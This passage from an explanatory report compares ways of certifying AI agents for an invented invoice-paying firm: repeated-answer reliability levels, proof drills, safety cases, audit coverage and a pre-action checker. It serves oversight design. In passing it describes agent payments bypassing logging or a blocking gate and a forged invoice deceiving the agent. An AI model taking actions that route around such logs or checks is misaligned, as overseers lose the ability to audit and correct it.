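Mouzouni, whose experiments also exposed the leniency of model judges, certifies a system for one task at a time. The system answers each question several times, usually ten, and a program groups matching answers and ranks them by frequency. For n questions with known answers,

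reliability level = questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable ÷ (n + 1)

The level is an estimate, so Mouzouni also reports a lower bound with 95% confidence. Across five models, the levels range from 66.5% to 96.8% and the lower bounds from 61.4% to 95.3%. The results for GPT-4.1 alone vary almost as much.

| Task for GPT-4.1 | Reliability level | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (TruthfulQA) | 96.8% | 95.3% |
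| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Film recommendations (BigBench) | 75.4% | 68.9% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 69.9% | 61.4% |

A certifier that required 90% would therefore approve this model for mathematics and reject it for code. The highest figure is the least trustworthy because GPT-4.1 graded the TruthfulQA answers without using reference answers.

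The method has a separate guarantee for sets of answers. If the user chooses an error rate of 10%, for example, then at least 90% of the time the set contains an acceptable answer or carries a flag warning that the right answer may be missing. This holds however bad the system is, provided that the calibration questions and later questions are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. But on three of the five tasks, GPT-4.1's sets carried the flag for 72% to 90% of questions, including many that it had answered correctly, so the guarantee provides little information about any one answer.

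Mouzouni tested single answers, not agents that take many steps, and says the reliability level should never be the only evidence of safety. Using repeated answers also creates a problem for the invented firm. Suppose its agent has a 2% chance of making a random mistake each time it attempts an invoice. The most frequent of ten answers would almost always be right, so the reliability level on 500 invoices would be about 99.8%. But if the deployed agent decides only once per invoice, it will make about 40 wrong payments a month. The certificate would be accurate only if the deployed agent also used the most frequent of ten answers.

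### Proof drills and safety cases

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes testing whether an organisation can account for one real case. A team has a limited time to assemble a file on a recent outcome that an AI system influenced. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some work, with the limit depending on risk. The file must contain:

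- the input, the output, the resulting action and any human edits, all with times
- the version of the system then in use, with its instructions, main settings and approved changes
- the inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible, the checks made, monitoring results for the period and the reasons for any later changes.

Failing a drill is a sign of a weakness to repair and retest, but it does not prove wrongdoing. A firm with a management-system certificate could still fail, because good written procedures do not guarantee that it can find the records for a particular payment.

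Drills are cheap but weak evidence about coverage. At the invented firm, 8% of actions lack an audit-grade record, so twelve drills a year on randomly chosen actions would have a 63% chance of including at least one such action. If only 0.1% lacked one, the chance would be 1.2%. Drills are useful because they show whether staff can combine records from several systems into an account an outsider can follow. As with sampling, the certifier should choose the case from an independent record.

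A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence: test results, comparisons with benchmarks, structured expert judgement and explanations of how a model produces its behaviour. If the invented firm claimed that its agent will not cause serious losses through payments, it would have to show that no payment can bypass the gate and that reviewers catch enough mistakes.

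The breadth of a safety case is useful, but it also makes the result depend on the assessor's judgement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a written case may no longer show that anyone understands the system. They blame pressure to work quickly and AI-generated documents that look coherent. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests of these abilities but do not yet know how well the tests work.

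Barrett and colleagues tried their approach on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The analysis raised timing problems, including the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the presence of code in products that customers have already bought. A coverage figure would not reveal either of these. The company would also have trouble getting evidence about the model it uses because, they say, frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models.

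### What each approach would find

The table compares the approaches on five faults at the invented firm. The entries are judgements made for this comparison, not experimental results. "Coverage" means audit-grade coverage of payments, checked against the bank statement.

| Fault | Coverage | Failure-rate test | Reliability level | Proof drill | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment logging fails for three hours | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the chosen payment is affected | Misses it if it happens after approval |
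| The agent always misreads one type of invoice | Misses it | Finds it if the test includes that type | Finds it if the test includes that type | May find it if the chosen payment is affected | Finds it if the evidence includes suitable tests |
| A forged invoice deceives the agent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May find it if the chosen payment is affected | May prevent it if the argument covers fraud |
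| An old connector allows unlogged payments | Finds it once the agent uses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the chosen payment used it | Finds it if the firm must rule out other routes |
| The clerk approves without reading | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it | Finds it if the evidence includes planted errors |

Coverage and the two statistical tests find entirely different faults, so neither can replace the other. A safety case could address all five faults, but only if the people writing it think of them and someone keeps it up to date.

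### Coverage as a necessary condition

A certifier could require a minimum level of coverage but use another test to support the claim of safety. Coverage would then help show whether that test still applies. A certificate based on a failure rate holds only while real invoices resemble those in the test, and the firm needs records of real invoices to check this. A certificate based on a reliability level requires fresh cases when the agent or its work changes, and the firm can take these from the log.

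This design also gives a reason for choosing a particular threshold. Suppose the certifier will accept wrong payments up to a share δ of the total. An expert checks every payment that has an adequate record and finds wrong ones amounting to a share f of the total. If every payment without an adequate record counts as wrong, as under the full charge for missing records, the firm meets the limit only if

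coverage ≥ 1 − (δ − f)

If the certifier allows ten wrong payments out of 2,000 and the expert finds six, up to four other payments may lack adequate records, so coverage must be at least 99.8%. If the expert finds nine, coverage must be at least 99.95%. The formula assumes that the expert recognises every mistake and that the certifier knows the total from the bank.

Coverage could also be combined with a check that runs before each action. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system in which an AI model proposes actions and a separate program blocks any that do not provably meet stated conditions. In a test on a computer's file system, it blocked 67% of deliberately unsafe actions, well short of its 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked none of the legitimate deletions and similar actions. Its log showed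 which conditions were missing, so the operator can use it to improve the system.

Coverage matters here because some actions may bypass the program. If a tenth of unsafe actions bypassed it, a 67% blocking rate would fall to about 60%. The conditions also limit what the program can prove. It could confirm that a payment goes to the supplier's bank account on file, but not that the supplier is honest.

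A second test makes it harder for a good operator to pass, as do separate samples for each stratum. The extra burden is reasonable for payments, where an unrecorded mistake can be expensive. For harmless reads at a small firm, occasional proof drills may be enough without a numerical threshold.

Even with a second test, buyers may take a high coverage figure as a measure of safety. The certificate should therefore first state the safety claim and the test behind it, then give coverage as the share of actions for which someone can check that claim.
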